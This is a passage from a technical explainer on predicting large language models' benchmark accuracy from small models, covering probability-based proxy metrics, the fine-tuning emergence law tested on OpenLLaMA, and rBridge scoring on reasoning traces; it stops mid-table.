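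The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the scores kept the same order across benchmarks, model families and several ways of summarising the correlations. The order held in at least 82% of cases under Pearson correlation, and in at least 86% and 90% under two kinds of rank correlation. INCITE was something of an outlier, perhaps because its training data contained benchmark questions.

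Part of the final drop in correlation, from share to accuracy, comes from how rank correlation treats ties. If only the largest of eight models of increasing size gets a question right, the rank correlation between compute and accuracy is only 0.58 because the seven wrong answers are tied, even though accuracy never falls as the models get larger. Ties cannot explain the much bigger drop between vocabulary probability and share, since both are continuous.

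A correlation for a single question is also a poor guide to how predictable a whole benchmark is. Suppose that on each of 1,000 questions, the chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 60% between two models. The second model could easily miss a question that the first got right, but the average rises by 20 points, and its standard error is only about 1.6 points if the questions are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of the wrong options do not simply average out, because accuracy depends on them in a non-linear way. For example, if larger models systematically give more probability to a certain kind of wrong answer, averaging over more questions of that kind will not remove the effect. But they also cite two earlier studies that found scores aggregated over many benchmarks easier to predict than scores on single tasks, so some of the noise evidently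 does cancel.

The study also measured correlations across all the models in each family, including the largest, and did not test whether the small models could forecast the performance of the large ones. It is good evidence about where the relationship with compute weakens, but weaker evidence about how large the resulting forecast errors would be.

### What happens to the wrong options as models grow

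Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to the wrong options typically rises with compute. On several benchmarks, it was strongly and positively related to the probability of the correct option. The correct option's share of the options' total probability would be easy to forecast if the probability of the wrong options instead stayed constant, or fell as the correct option gained.

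This makes sense if the options appear only after the question, as possible continuations. A nearly untrained model spreads its probability over a vast number of strings, most of them irrelevant. Training moves probability towards sensible answers, and the wrong options in a good multiple-choice test also sound sensible. The correct and wrong options therefore both gain probability, and accuracy improves only where the correct one gains faster.

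The probability of the correct option is too loosely related to the probability of the wrong options to remove the uncertainty. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude between questions and models. Forecasting the average probability of the wrong options would not be enough either, because the correct option has to be more probable than the strongest of them.

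Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every option of every question, and predicting when the correct option overtakes its strongest rival. They leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. When two options are close, small errors can reverse the prediction. Suppose a forecast puts the NLL of the correct option at 1.60 nats and that of its strongest rival at 1.70, which predicts that the model will get the question right. If the true values are 1.66 and 1.64, both forecasts were within 4%, but the model gets the question wrong.

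*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) later found the same divide between likelihood and share when studying retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Retrieval helped smaller and less trained models most when measured by the likelihood of the correct answer alone, but it helped larger and more trained models most when the correct answer was measured against the competing options. This reversal occurred on five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, and it already appeared under the Brier score, before the top-scoring option was selected as the answer.

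The same study gives some evidence that accuracy is not inherently harder to model. Its formula for the rate of wrong choices had an average relative error of 6.30% on held-out data, compared with 6.29% for the likelihood of the correct answer. This comparison favours accuracy because it leaves out benchmarks on which the fit for wrong choices was unstable. Still, where the fit is stable, competition between answer options may change the trend without making it much less regular.

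### The effect of answer length and question format

The formulas above treat each option as a single item, but an option usually consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Long options therefore tend to have low probabilities even when they are correct. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the option's log-likelihood by its length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, defines the loss on a question as the NLL of the correct option divided by its length in bytes.

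Correcting for length can change which option scores highest. If a 5-character option has a log-likelihood of −4 and a 20-character option has −8, the short one is about 55 times as probable. Per character, their log-likelihoods are −0.8 and −0.4, so the long one scores higher. The correction also brings their shares of the probability closer together, from 98% for the short option and 2% for the long one to about 40% and 60%.

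The evaluator divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. Magnusson and colleagues print definitions that divide the probability itself, presumably as shorthand. Taken literally, those definitions would penalise long options twice, turning 55 to 1 into about 220 to 1. Anyone who compares published probabilities of the correct answer needs to know which calculation the evaluator used.

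The layout of the question matters as well. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) adds a hybrid to the cloze and lettered layouts:

| Layout | Does the prompt list the options? | Text whose probability the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | No | The full text of each option |
| Lettered | Yes, with letters | The letters A, B, C and D |
| Hybrid | Yes, without letters | The full text of each option |

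In the lettered layout, a model that has learned the format puts nearly all its probability on the four letters. If the letters total 0.98 and the correct one has 0.30, its share of that total is 0.306, almost the same as its vocabulary probability. The correct letter can then gain probability only if the wrong ones lose it. In the cloze layout, the options together may have only a tiny fraction of the probability, so all of them can gain at once. A finding about "the probability of the correct answer" in one layout may therefore not hold in another.

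### Four scores for ranking training data

A developer choosing between training datasets can use several of these quantities as a proxy metric. Magnusson and colleagues compared four, averaging each over all the questions in a benchmark. The last two columns show their values for the question in the worked example, without correction for length.

| Score | Calculation for one question | Smaller model | Larger model |
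|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Vocabulary probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Normalised correct probability | Correct probability divided by total probability | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Total probability | Sum of the vocabulary probabilities of all options | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Margin | Correct probability minus that of the strongest wrong option | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Normalised correct probability is another name for the share. The margin is closest to accuracy, because it is positive exactly when the model gets the question right. But unlike the share, it depends on the options' total probability, so doubling the probability of every option would double the margin and leave the share unchanged.

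Total probability gives wrong options as much credit as the correct one, but Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may show whether a model was trained on text from the relevant field. A model trained on a lot of biology will give all four answers to a biology question a higher probability than one trained on none. This is useful to a developer comparing datasets even if the model cannot yet tell the answers apart, and it helps explain why correct probability and total probability often do at least as well as the alternatives when the proxy model is very small. It is also a weakness, because a dataset could raise both scores by teaching the style of exam answers without making the model any better at choosing between them.

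How the evaluator averages over questions also affects the result. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on an easy question and 0.001 on a hard one, and further training raises the second figure to 0.01. The average probability rises only from 0.2505 to 0.255, while the average NLL falls from 3.80 to 2.65 nats. Average probability mostly reflects questions on which the model already does fairly well, while average NLL is very sensitive to questions on which it does badly. A small proxy model may do badly on nearly all the questions in a hard benchmark, so average NLL will show progress that hardly changes the average probability. Average NLL will also give great weight to a few badly worded questions whose reference answers have a low probability under every model.

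### Problems without listed options

GSM8K and MATH500 don't list answer options, so a share, margin or total can't be calculated across them. The only measure left is the vocabulary probability of the reference answer. Using it avoids the problem of forecasting the wrong options but creates a bigger one, because the proxy metric measures the probability the model gives to a supplied answer, while the benchmark tests whether the model can generate a correct answer itself.

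Take a problem of the GSM8K type: a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59, so how many are left? The answer is 84 − 59 = 25. The simplest score is the probability of "25" directly after the question:

proxy score = P(25 | question)

On the benchmark itself, the model writes out its working before it answers. If it samples from its own probabilities, its chance of success is a sum over all the working it might write:

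chance of success = Σ P(working | question) × P(25 | question, working)

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) note in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that performance on such benchmarks depends on text that the model generates, and therefore also on how the evaluator samples it. A model could raise its chance of success by becoming much better at writing "7 × 12 = 84" and then subtracting 59, yet remain unable to produce 25 without intermediate steps. The proxy score would not reflect this improvement at all.

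The proxy score can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. If a model treats all whole numbers up to 1,000 as equally likely, "25" has a probability of 0.001. If it then learns that answers to school problems are usually below 100, the probability rises to about 0.01. That improves the NLL by 2.30 nats, even if the model cannot multiply or subtract. Preferring round numbers, or numbers that appear in the question, would shift the score similarly.

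Worked examples in the prompt can make this problem worse. Koh and colleagues use five in all their evaluations. After such a prompt, a model that has learned the format well will predict that working comes next, so it will give a bare number a very low probability. If the evaluator scores the bare number, a better model could even get a lower score than a worse one.

The wording of the reference answer adds more noise. "25", "25 pencils" and "There are 25 left" are all correct, but the score counts only the probability of the one the evaluator chose. If a model shifts probability from the bare number to the full sentence, its score falls even though it is just as likely to be right.

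Koh and colleagues offer a more general explanation for such weak signals. A small model has learned mostly from long, continuous texts and does not generalise well beyond them, so its probabilities are informative only for reference answers that resemble those texts. They measured resemblance by the NLL that a 1B model gave to each benchmark's own reference answers. The NLL fell smoothly during training on benchmarks where it was low, but was at least as noisy as accuracy on those where it was high. In the same study, the probability of the correct answer under a 1B model explained only about 12% of the variation in a 13B model's GSM8K accuracy.

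The NLL is an imperfect test of resemblance, however. A model may give "25" a low probability because bare numbers rarely follow word problems in its training data, or because it cannot do the arithmetic. Rewriting the reference answer in a more natural form would help in the first case but not the second.

Comparisons of training datasets suggest that the difficulty lies in the link between probability and accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues used small models' correct probability to predict which of two datasets would give a larger model higher accuracy. The predictions were right about 80% of the time on two code benchmarks but were near the level of guessing on two mathematics benchmarks. When they instead predicted which dataset would give the larger model a higher correct probability, they were right more than 80% of the time on mathematics too. However, the larger models had only about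 1 billion parameters, and models of that size solve so few mathematics problems that there may have been little real difference in accuracy to predict.

An evaluator could instead let the proxy model write its own working and then measure the probability of "25". A small model's working is usually wrong, and the score depends heavily on which attempt it produces. Averaging over many attempts would remove this dependence, but the average converges on the model's chance of answering correctly, which is close to zero and takes many samples to measure.

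Supplying correct working has the opposite problem. After "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 =", the model only has to do one subtraction, and if the working already states the result, it only has to copy it. The probability it gives to the final number is then almost no evidence of whether it could have found the method. Patel and colleagues point out that a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps once it is given the earlier ones. In the pencil problem, those steps are the decisions to multiply 7 by 12 and to subtract 59, and a score that starts at the final number leaves both out.

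## Fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints to find where a capability will appear

When a small model scores at chance, a researcher can replace accuracy with a finer metric, or keep accuracy and change the model. Snell and colleagues change the model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on examples of the task. Its accuracy then rises above chance at an earlier stage of pretraining, and the more examples they use, the earlier this happens. They track how the point at which accuracy starts to rise shifts as they use fewer examples, and use this to estimate where it would be for a model that sees only a handful of examples in its prompt.

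### Where the score leaves its floor

Snell and colleagues compare models by pretraining loss instead of size or compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* had already defined an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Size is a poor guide to performance across model families. For example, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, despite using less training compute.

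To find the point of emergence, Snell and colleagues fit a hinge, a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

- Perf is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- L is its pretraining loss.
- B is the floor, usually the score from guessing.
- E is the loss at which accuracy leaves the floor, which is the point of emergence.
- A is the slope, or how much accuracy the model gains for each nat by which its loss falls below E.

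When L is above E, the term in brackets is negative, so the maximum is zero and accuracy stays at B. A real curve must eventually level off, and earlier work had fitted an exponential instead of a hinge. Snell and colleagues prefer the hinge because its bend marks exactly where the rise starts.

### The emergence law

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take several checkpoints from one small model's pretraining run and record the loss of each.
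2. Fine-tune a copy of every checkpoint on all the available task data, and further copies on random subsets of different sizes.
3. Measure the accuracy of each tuned copy on questions it has not seen.
4. For each amount of data, find the loss at which accuracy leaves its floor, and fit a curve to how that loss depends on the amount of data.
5. Follow the curve down to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

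The curve in the fourth step is the emergence law:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the logarithm is natural. C is the point of emergence with a single example, where the logarithm is zero. k sets the size of the shift, and α sets its shape. With α = 1, every tenfold cut in the data lowers E by the same amount. With a larger α, most of the shift comes from the biggest datasets, and the curve is almost flat near the few-shot end.

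Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that C = 1.7, k = 0.05 and α = 1. Then E is about 2.05 nats with 1,000 examples, 1.93 with 100 and 1.78 with 5. If the benchmark has four options, so that B = 25%, and accuracy rises by 100 percentage points per nat, the hinge gives these scores:

| Pretraining loss | Tuned on 1,000 examples | Tuned on 100 examples | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
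| 2.10 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.00 | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.90 | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| 1.80 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 1.70 | 60% | 48% | 33% |

If the small model finishes training at a loss of 1.90, the researcher sees only the first three rows. Few-shot accuracy is flat in these rows, but accuracy in the two tuned columns has already begun to rise, at a different loss in each. With enough tuned columns, the researcher can estimate k, α and C, and predict that few-shot accuracy will start to rise at a loss of 1.78.

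Snell and colleagues fit the hinge and the law together, choosing the values of A, B, k, α and C that minimise the squared error over all the fine-tuning results. This assumes that the slope A is the same for every amount of data. They give more weight to the small datasets, which lie closest to the few-shot case. The extrapolation is still long, because the smallest useful subsets often contain a few hundred examples and the prompts contain five to seven. The forecasts barely changed when they extrapolated to different values of D, from 1 to several times the number of prompt examples.

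An optional extra term lets the floor rise after fine-tuning. A tuned model can learn trivial regularities, such as which answer is most common. On GSM8K, a model that always gave the most common training answer would score 2.6%.

### Why a checkpoint can stand in for a finished model

Snell and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size. An early checkpoint of a 3B model can then take the place of a smaller, fully trained model. This saves a great deal of compute, because a single pretraining run supplies a whole series of weaker models instead of each point on the loss scale needing its own run. The forecast also relies on the equal-loss assumption when it applies a threshold from 3B checkpoints to larger models.

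Their own results support it. Checkpoints from models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, followed the same curve of accuracy against loss on all four benchmarks they tried, both with prompting and after fine-tuning.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the assumption much more widely, with over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Model size, the amount of text the model can read at once and the learning-rate schedule had almost no effect on the relationship. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, changed it only slightly. Changing the pretraining data changed it a great deal, as some of their models with about 420 million parameters show:

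| Architecture | Pretraining data | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, while C4 is a more general sample of the web. The two Mamba models predict ordinary text almost equally well, but the one trained on C4 does far worse on the benchmark answers. Most of the gap comes from MMLU, where the C4 model's loss is 5.04, compared with 2.14 for the FineWeb-Edu model. The C4 model is slightly better on two tests of common sense. So a threshold measured on models trained on one of these datasets would not apply to models trained on the other.

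This evidence is about the loss on the correct answer, but accuracy also depends on the wrong options. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) checked accuracy directly in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained transformers of two designs, which place the normalisation layers differently, and plotted accuracy on several easy benchmarks against pretraining loss. Both designs followed the same trend. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss), and they too warn that it stops holding when the data change. Their models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the best evidence about accuracy on harder benchmarks still comes from Snell and colleagues.

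The relationship between loss and accuracy can change even when the data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, shifts it. They also cite work in which it changed markedly when researchers built a model up by gradually adding layers. Some checkpoints with very high loss also departed from their fitted curves. That could affect the emergence law, because some of its fits include checkpoints trained on only 10 billion of an eventual trillion tokens.

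Checkpoints with the same average accuracy can also differ in which questions they solve. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes questions that the model could solve at one stage of training but not at the end. A benchmark average over hundreds of questions can stay reliable despite such changes, but a forecast based on a few of those questions might not.

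### When equal loss hides a difference in fine-tuning

The emergence law also depends on checkpoints responding consistently to fine-tuning, which pretraining loss does not guarantee. The main example in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is OLMo-1B, an open model with public checkpoints. The model kept improving as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on ARC than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion, even though Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint separately.

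Further pretraining can eventually make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that the longer a model has trained, the more of its earlier learning it loses when its parameters change by a given amount, until this loss outweighs the gain from further pretraining. In an emergence-law fit, the effect would lower the tuned accuracy of the latest checkpoints, which are the most informative ones.

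Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, so checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as training length. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training separate small models, each to the end of its own schedule, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. This growing sensitivity may not matter for moderately trained models. OLMo-1B began to decline beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas the 3B model that Snell and colleagues used had seen about 330. OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

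Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar problem with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and is usually set to 0.1. For a 1B model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but the model trained with 0.3 did best on average after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay made no difference, but they tried only values up to 0.1 and did not fine-tune.

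Two models with the same loss can score differently after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to their few-shot ability, such as different weight decay during pretraining. This is a smaller problem for the emergence law than for comparisons between separately trained models, because weight decay usually stays fixed within one pretraining run.

### The tests on OpenLLaMA

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA V1, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. They fitted it to between six and nine checkpoints of the 3B model and checked the result on the 7B and 13B models. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The GSM8K training examples included worked solutions. MMLU has no official training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions.

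They obtained the true point of emergence by fitting the hinge to the few-shot scores of all three model sizes. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of that point, and all four forecasts did.

| Benchmark | Predicted point (nats) | True point (nats) | Error | 90% interval for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
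| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 |

The errors are small, but the intervals are too narrow. On two of the four tasks, MMLU and CoLA, the true point lies outside the 90% interval. If the tasks were independent, well-calibrated intervals would miss at least twice only about 5% of the time. The intervals come from a sampling procedure that was unstable until Snell and colleagues adjusted one of its settings. A second method of estimating uncertainty missed on the same two tasks.

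The GSM8K forecast also relied partly on models that were already past the true point of emergence. Three of the 3B checkpoints were past it despite scoring below 3%, and nobody would have known this without the larger models.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

To test how far ahead they could predict a capability, Snell and colleagues removed the latest 3B checkpoints one by one and repeated the fit. They then divided the compute of the first model past the point of emergence by the compute of the best model in the earliest successful fit. This ratio was 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

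The 0.1-nat tolerance makes these leads less impressive. By Snell and colleagues' figures, the loss of LLaMA 2 fell by 0.1 nats between the 13B and 34B models, which trained on the same number of tokens and so differed 2.6-fold in compute. If OpenLLaMA behaves similarly, a forecast could be wrong by more than the lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA and still count as a success. The MMLU forecast with a 4.3-fold lead was off by 0.076 nats, or roughly a factor of two in compute.

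Beyond these leads, the forecasts often fail badly. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 nats to 0.985. On MMLU, the error was 0.076 without the last two checkpoints, 0.664 without the last three and 2.308 without the last four. The GSM8K forecasts were steadier. They narrowly failed without the last three checkpoints, with an error of 0.110, and succeeded without the last four, with an error of 0.044.

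An error of one nat corresponds to a factor of thousands in compute at the LLaMA 2 rate. The uncertainty interval would not have alerted a user to the failed CommonsenseQA forecast, because 90% of the sampled predictions were between 0.858 and 1.800 nats away from the truth.

The prediction error also depends on the choice of fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets of each size to reduce noise. The CommonsenseQA error was 1.557 nats with only the first set of subsets and 0.035 with only the second. Leaving out the three smallest subset sizes raised the CoLA error to 1.513, presumably because the curve then had to extend much further to reach the few-shot case. Leaving out the two largest sizes raised the MMLU error similarly.

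Reliable forecasts therefore take many fine-tuning runs. The subset sizes and checkpoints they list add up to 78 runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, not counting the search for good training settings. Each run uses little compute compared with pretraining, and they found that far fewer runs were sometimes enough, but they had no rule for choosing which ones in advance.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score with a thousandfold lead in compute, but its problem was easier because the smaller models could already solve some of the tasks. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their lead is shorter and say that high-stakes uses may require much longer ones.

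### Two applications: choosing data and forecasting APPS

Comparing pretraining datasets takes a lot of compute if their benefits show up only in large models. Snell and colleagues tested the law on this problem using OpenLLaMA V2, a second series trained on a different mixture of web text and code. They measured both series' loss on C4 because losses on different training data are not comparable. On MMLU, the law predicted emergence at 2.254 nats for V1 and 2.311 for V2. The true points were 2.226 and 2.318, so the law correctly predicted emergence at a higher loss for V2, which Snell and colleagues interpret as a sign of better data.

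This is encouraging but weak evidence. There is only one pair, and chance alone would order it correctly half the time. The two series also use different tokenizers, which can change the loss per token even on identical text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoid this by measuring loss per byte. A higher C4 loss at emergence also does not necessarily mean better data. A model whose training data look less like C4 will have a higher C4 loss at any level of ability, and may need just as much compute to reach emergence. A developer would therefore want to compare how much compute each series needs before the capability emerges.

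The other application was to forecast the point of emergence on APPS, which nobody yet knew. APPS is a set of programming problems much harder than HumanEval. The 7B and 13B LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of them at the first attempt, and the 70B model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and the law predicted few-shot emergence at a loss of about 1.36 nats, compared with 1.50 for the 70B model.

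To turn this into a model size, Snell and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, read from a published graph. The result was about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 244 to 509 billion. Their alternative method gave 225 to 830 billion. Neither interval includes error from converting loss to size, a conversion that extrapolates from four points. They also fitted the hinge to only three models, the minimum needed to fit it.

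The forecast is untested because it applies only to a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2, and Meta has not released one. The experiment does show that fine-tuning shifts the point of emergence on a difficult task and in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create it?

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It may bring out an ability that the model already has but cannot use when prompted. It may also speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or teach the model something new.

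They compared several ways of adapting the OpenLLaMA models to MMLU. Giving five examples in the prompt instead of none did not shift the point at which performance rose above chance. Prefix tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a short series of artificial inputs to place before the question, did not shift it either. It improved only the models that were already above chance.

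Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tightly restricts how fine-tuning can change the parameters. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers independently, whereas rank-1 LoRA, the most restricted form, trains only 8,000. Even rank-1 LoRA shifted the point of emergence about as far as full fine-tuning did.

Such a small adjustment probably could not teach a model the contents of 57 academic subjects, though it could easily teach a simpler skill, such as matching a known answer to the right letter. The LoRA result therefore suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge. The failure of prefix tuning is harder to interpret, because longer prefixes made training unstable. Snell and colleagues add that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples might have an effect that five examples did not. Other researchers use partial hints instead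 to shift the point at which a capability appears.

Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, examined the internals of GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on a decision task adapted from neuroscience. The model depended heavily on what it had learned in pretraining, especially in its later layers. A copy trained on the task from scratch developed different, more specialised mechanisms. This supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing abilities, though GPT-2 is a small, old model and the study covers a single task.

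Fine-tuning can also hide the effect of pretraining. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared models with 16 million parameters on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The models differed clearly in how well they predicted text, but after full fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Models with random parameters and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning, so the scores contained almost no information about pretraining.

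The early checkpoints in Snell and colleagues' experiments partly test whether fine-tuning data alone can produce the ability. On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints stayed at the floor even after fine-tuning on all the data, so the data was not enough. On CoLA, fine-tuning on all the data lifted every checkpoint above the floor, and a bend in the performance curve appeared only with less data.

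Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters little for the forecast, as long as the effect fades smoothly as the dataset shrinks. But the model may learn the task from large datasets, while small ones only bring out what it already knows. The results from large datasets would then follow a different curve from the one that leads to the few-shot case, and the extrapolation would start in the wrong direction.

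### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) approaches the question by comparing developers' models. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's format or subject during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining mixture. It differs from training on the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

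Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both differences shrank to half a point. The older models gained much more from this, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

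On ARC-Challenge, newer and older models did equally well in the cloze format, but the newer models led by 12 points when the same questions had lettered options. On MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared in the cloze format. Newer models thus seem to do better on MMLU mainly because practice has made them better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they know more.

Fine-tuning also moved the point of emergence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a hinge function to MMLU accuracy against log pretraining compute, using only the older models, and repeated the fit as fine-tuning progressed.

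| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU accuracy leaves chance (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

The overall shift in the point of emergence is a factor of 23. More task data again makes the capability emerge earlier, here across a wider range of models than Snell and colleagues studied and with scale measured in compute instead of loss. None of the Pythia models beat chance on MMLU before tuning, so a developer could not have known whether making them larger was worthwhile. After tuning, they followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

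For MMLU, this is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly reveals knowledge by teaching a format. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a model a good deal of mathematics as well as how to present an answer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar contrast among thousands of models. On a hard test of general knowledge, base models already scored close to the best that developers achieve with further training at the same compute, but on competition mathematics they scored far below it.

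Training on the test task also limits what the emergence law can predict about future models. The law assumes that the target model learns from the same data as the proxy. If developers keep adding question-and-answer data, as they did after 2023, the next generation will start to succeed at a higher loss, and with less compute, than the law predicts from today's checkpoints. For a team that wants early warning of a dangerous capability, this error is worse than the opposite one, because the capability would appear before the team expects it.

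### Using the tuned accuracy directly

Intermediate supervised fine-tuning (iSFT) is a simpler procedure. The researcher fine-tunes each checkpoint on one fixed dataset and uses the resulting accuracy as the proxy metric. Koh and colleagues use iSFT as a baseline for their own method.

In the invented example, iSFT with 1,000 examples is one column of the table. A researcher would see accuracy rise from 25% to 30% and then 40%, and would know that the model was learning something relevant. But the same three numbers would fit a few-shot point of emergence at either 1.78 or 1.60 nats, because a researcher can't tell from a single amount of data how fast the effect of tuning fades. Predicting a larger model's few-shot accuracy from iSFT requires a separate formula, fitted to models whose scores on both are known.

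iSFT's advantages are that it needs only one run per checkpoint and avoids the long extrapolation that makes the emergence law fragile. It can also be more relevant, since developers rarely release a base model without further training. Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models often scored lower than smaller ones, while the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. However, those best scores came from many developers' attempts, and one fixed fine-tuning recipe may fall well short of them.

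Whether a developer should use iSFT to choose between two pretraining runs depends on whether the large model will be fine-tuned. Between Han and colleagues' weight-decay settings of 0.1 and 0.3, a developer would choose 0.3 based on iSFT on their reasoning tasks, but 0.1 based on pretraining loss. The iSFT ranking is the better guide if the developer plans to fine-tune the large model on similar tasks. If people will only prompt the large model, the ranking may be less useful, because a high iSFT score may reflect how easily the small model adapts to fine-tuning.

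## Scoring a small model on a worked solution written by a stronger one

Fine-tuning for a forecast can take dozens of extra training runs. It takes less compute to leave the small model unchanged and measure how well it predicts a good solution. At each position, the evaluator records the probability the model gave to the next token in the solution. A model that could not solve the pencil problem alone may still give a high probability to "12" after "There are 7 boxes of 12 pencils, so multiply 7 by". As the model learns more about this kind of reasoning, it should predict more of the solution.

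The small model's input is a reasoning trace, a step-by-step solution that usually comes from a stronger model. rBridge, which Koh and colleagues published in September 2025, scores the small model by its average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the trace, with more weight on tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability. In May 2026, Patel and colleagues proposed 80 statistics of the small model's predictions, none of which requires the stronger model's probabilities.

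### How rBridge calculates its score

The calculation for one problem has six steps:

1. Ask a strong model to solve the problem and return its reasoning and its final answer in separate fields. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it choose its most probable token every time.
2. Keep the reasoning, discard the final-answer field, and record the probability that the strong model gave to each token it wrote.
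3. Have the small model read the question and the reasoning, and calculate its NLL on each token.
4. For each of the small model's tokens, average the strong model's probabilities over the letters in that token.
5. Rescale these averages so that the lowest in the trace becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
6. Multiply each NLL by its rescaled weight, and take the mean over all the tokens.

As a formula, for a trace of n tokens:

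score = (1/n) · Σ w_i · (−ln p_small(token_i))

w_i = (c_i − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

Here c_i is the strong model's average probability over the letters of token i, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest values of c_i in the trace. A lower score is better.

The averaging over letters is necessary because the two models may split the same text into different tokens. Each letter takes the probability of the strong model's token that contains it. Suppose that part of a trace for the pencil problem reads "Next, subtract 59". The strong model splits it into "Next" (probability 0.50), "," (1.00), "subtract" (0.90) and "59" (1.00), while the small model splits it into "Next,", "sub", "tract" and "59". Four of the five characters in "Next," have a probability of 0.50 and one has 1.00, so the average is 0.60. Both halves of "subtract" get 0.90. With invented probabilities for the small model,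 and ignoring spaces, the calculation is:

| Small model's token | Strong model's average probability | Weight after rescaling | Small model's probability | NLL (nats) | Weighted NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
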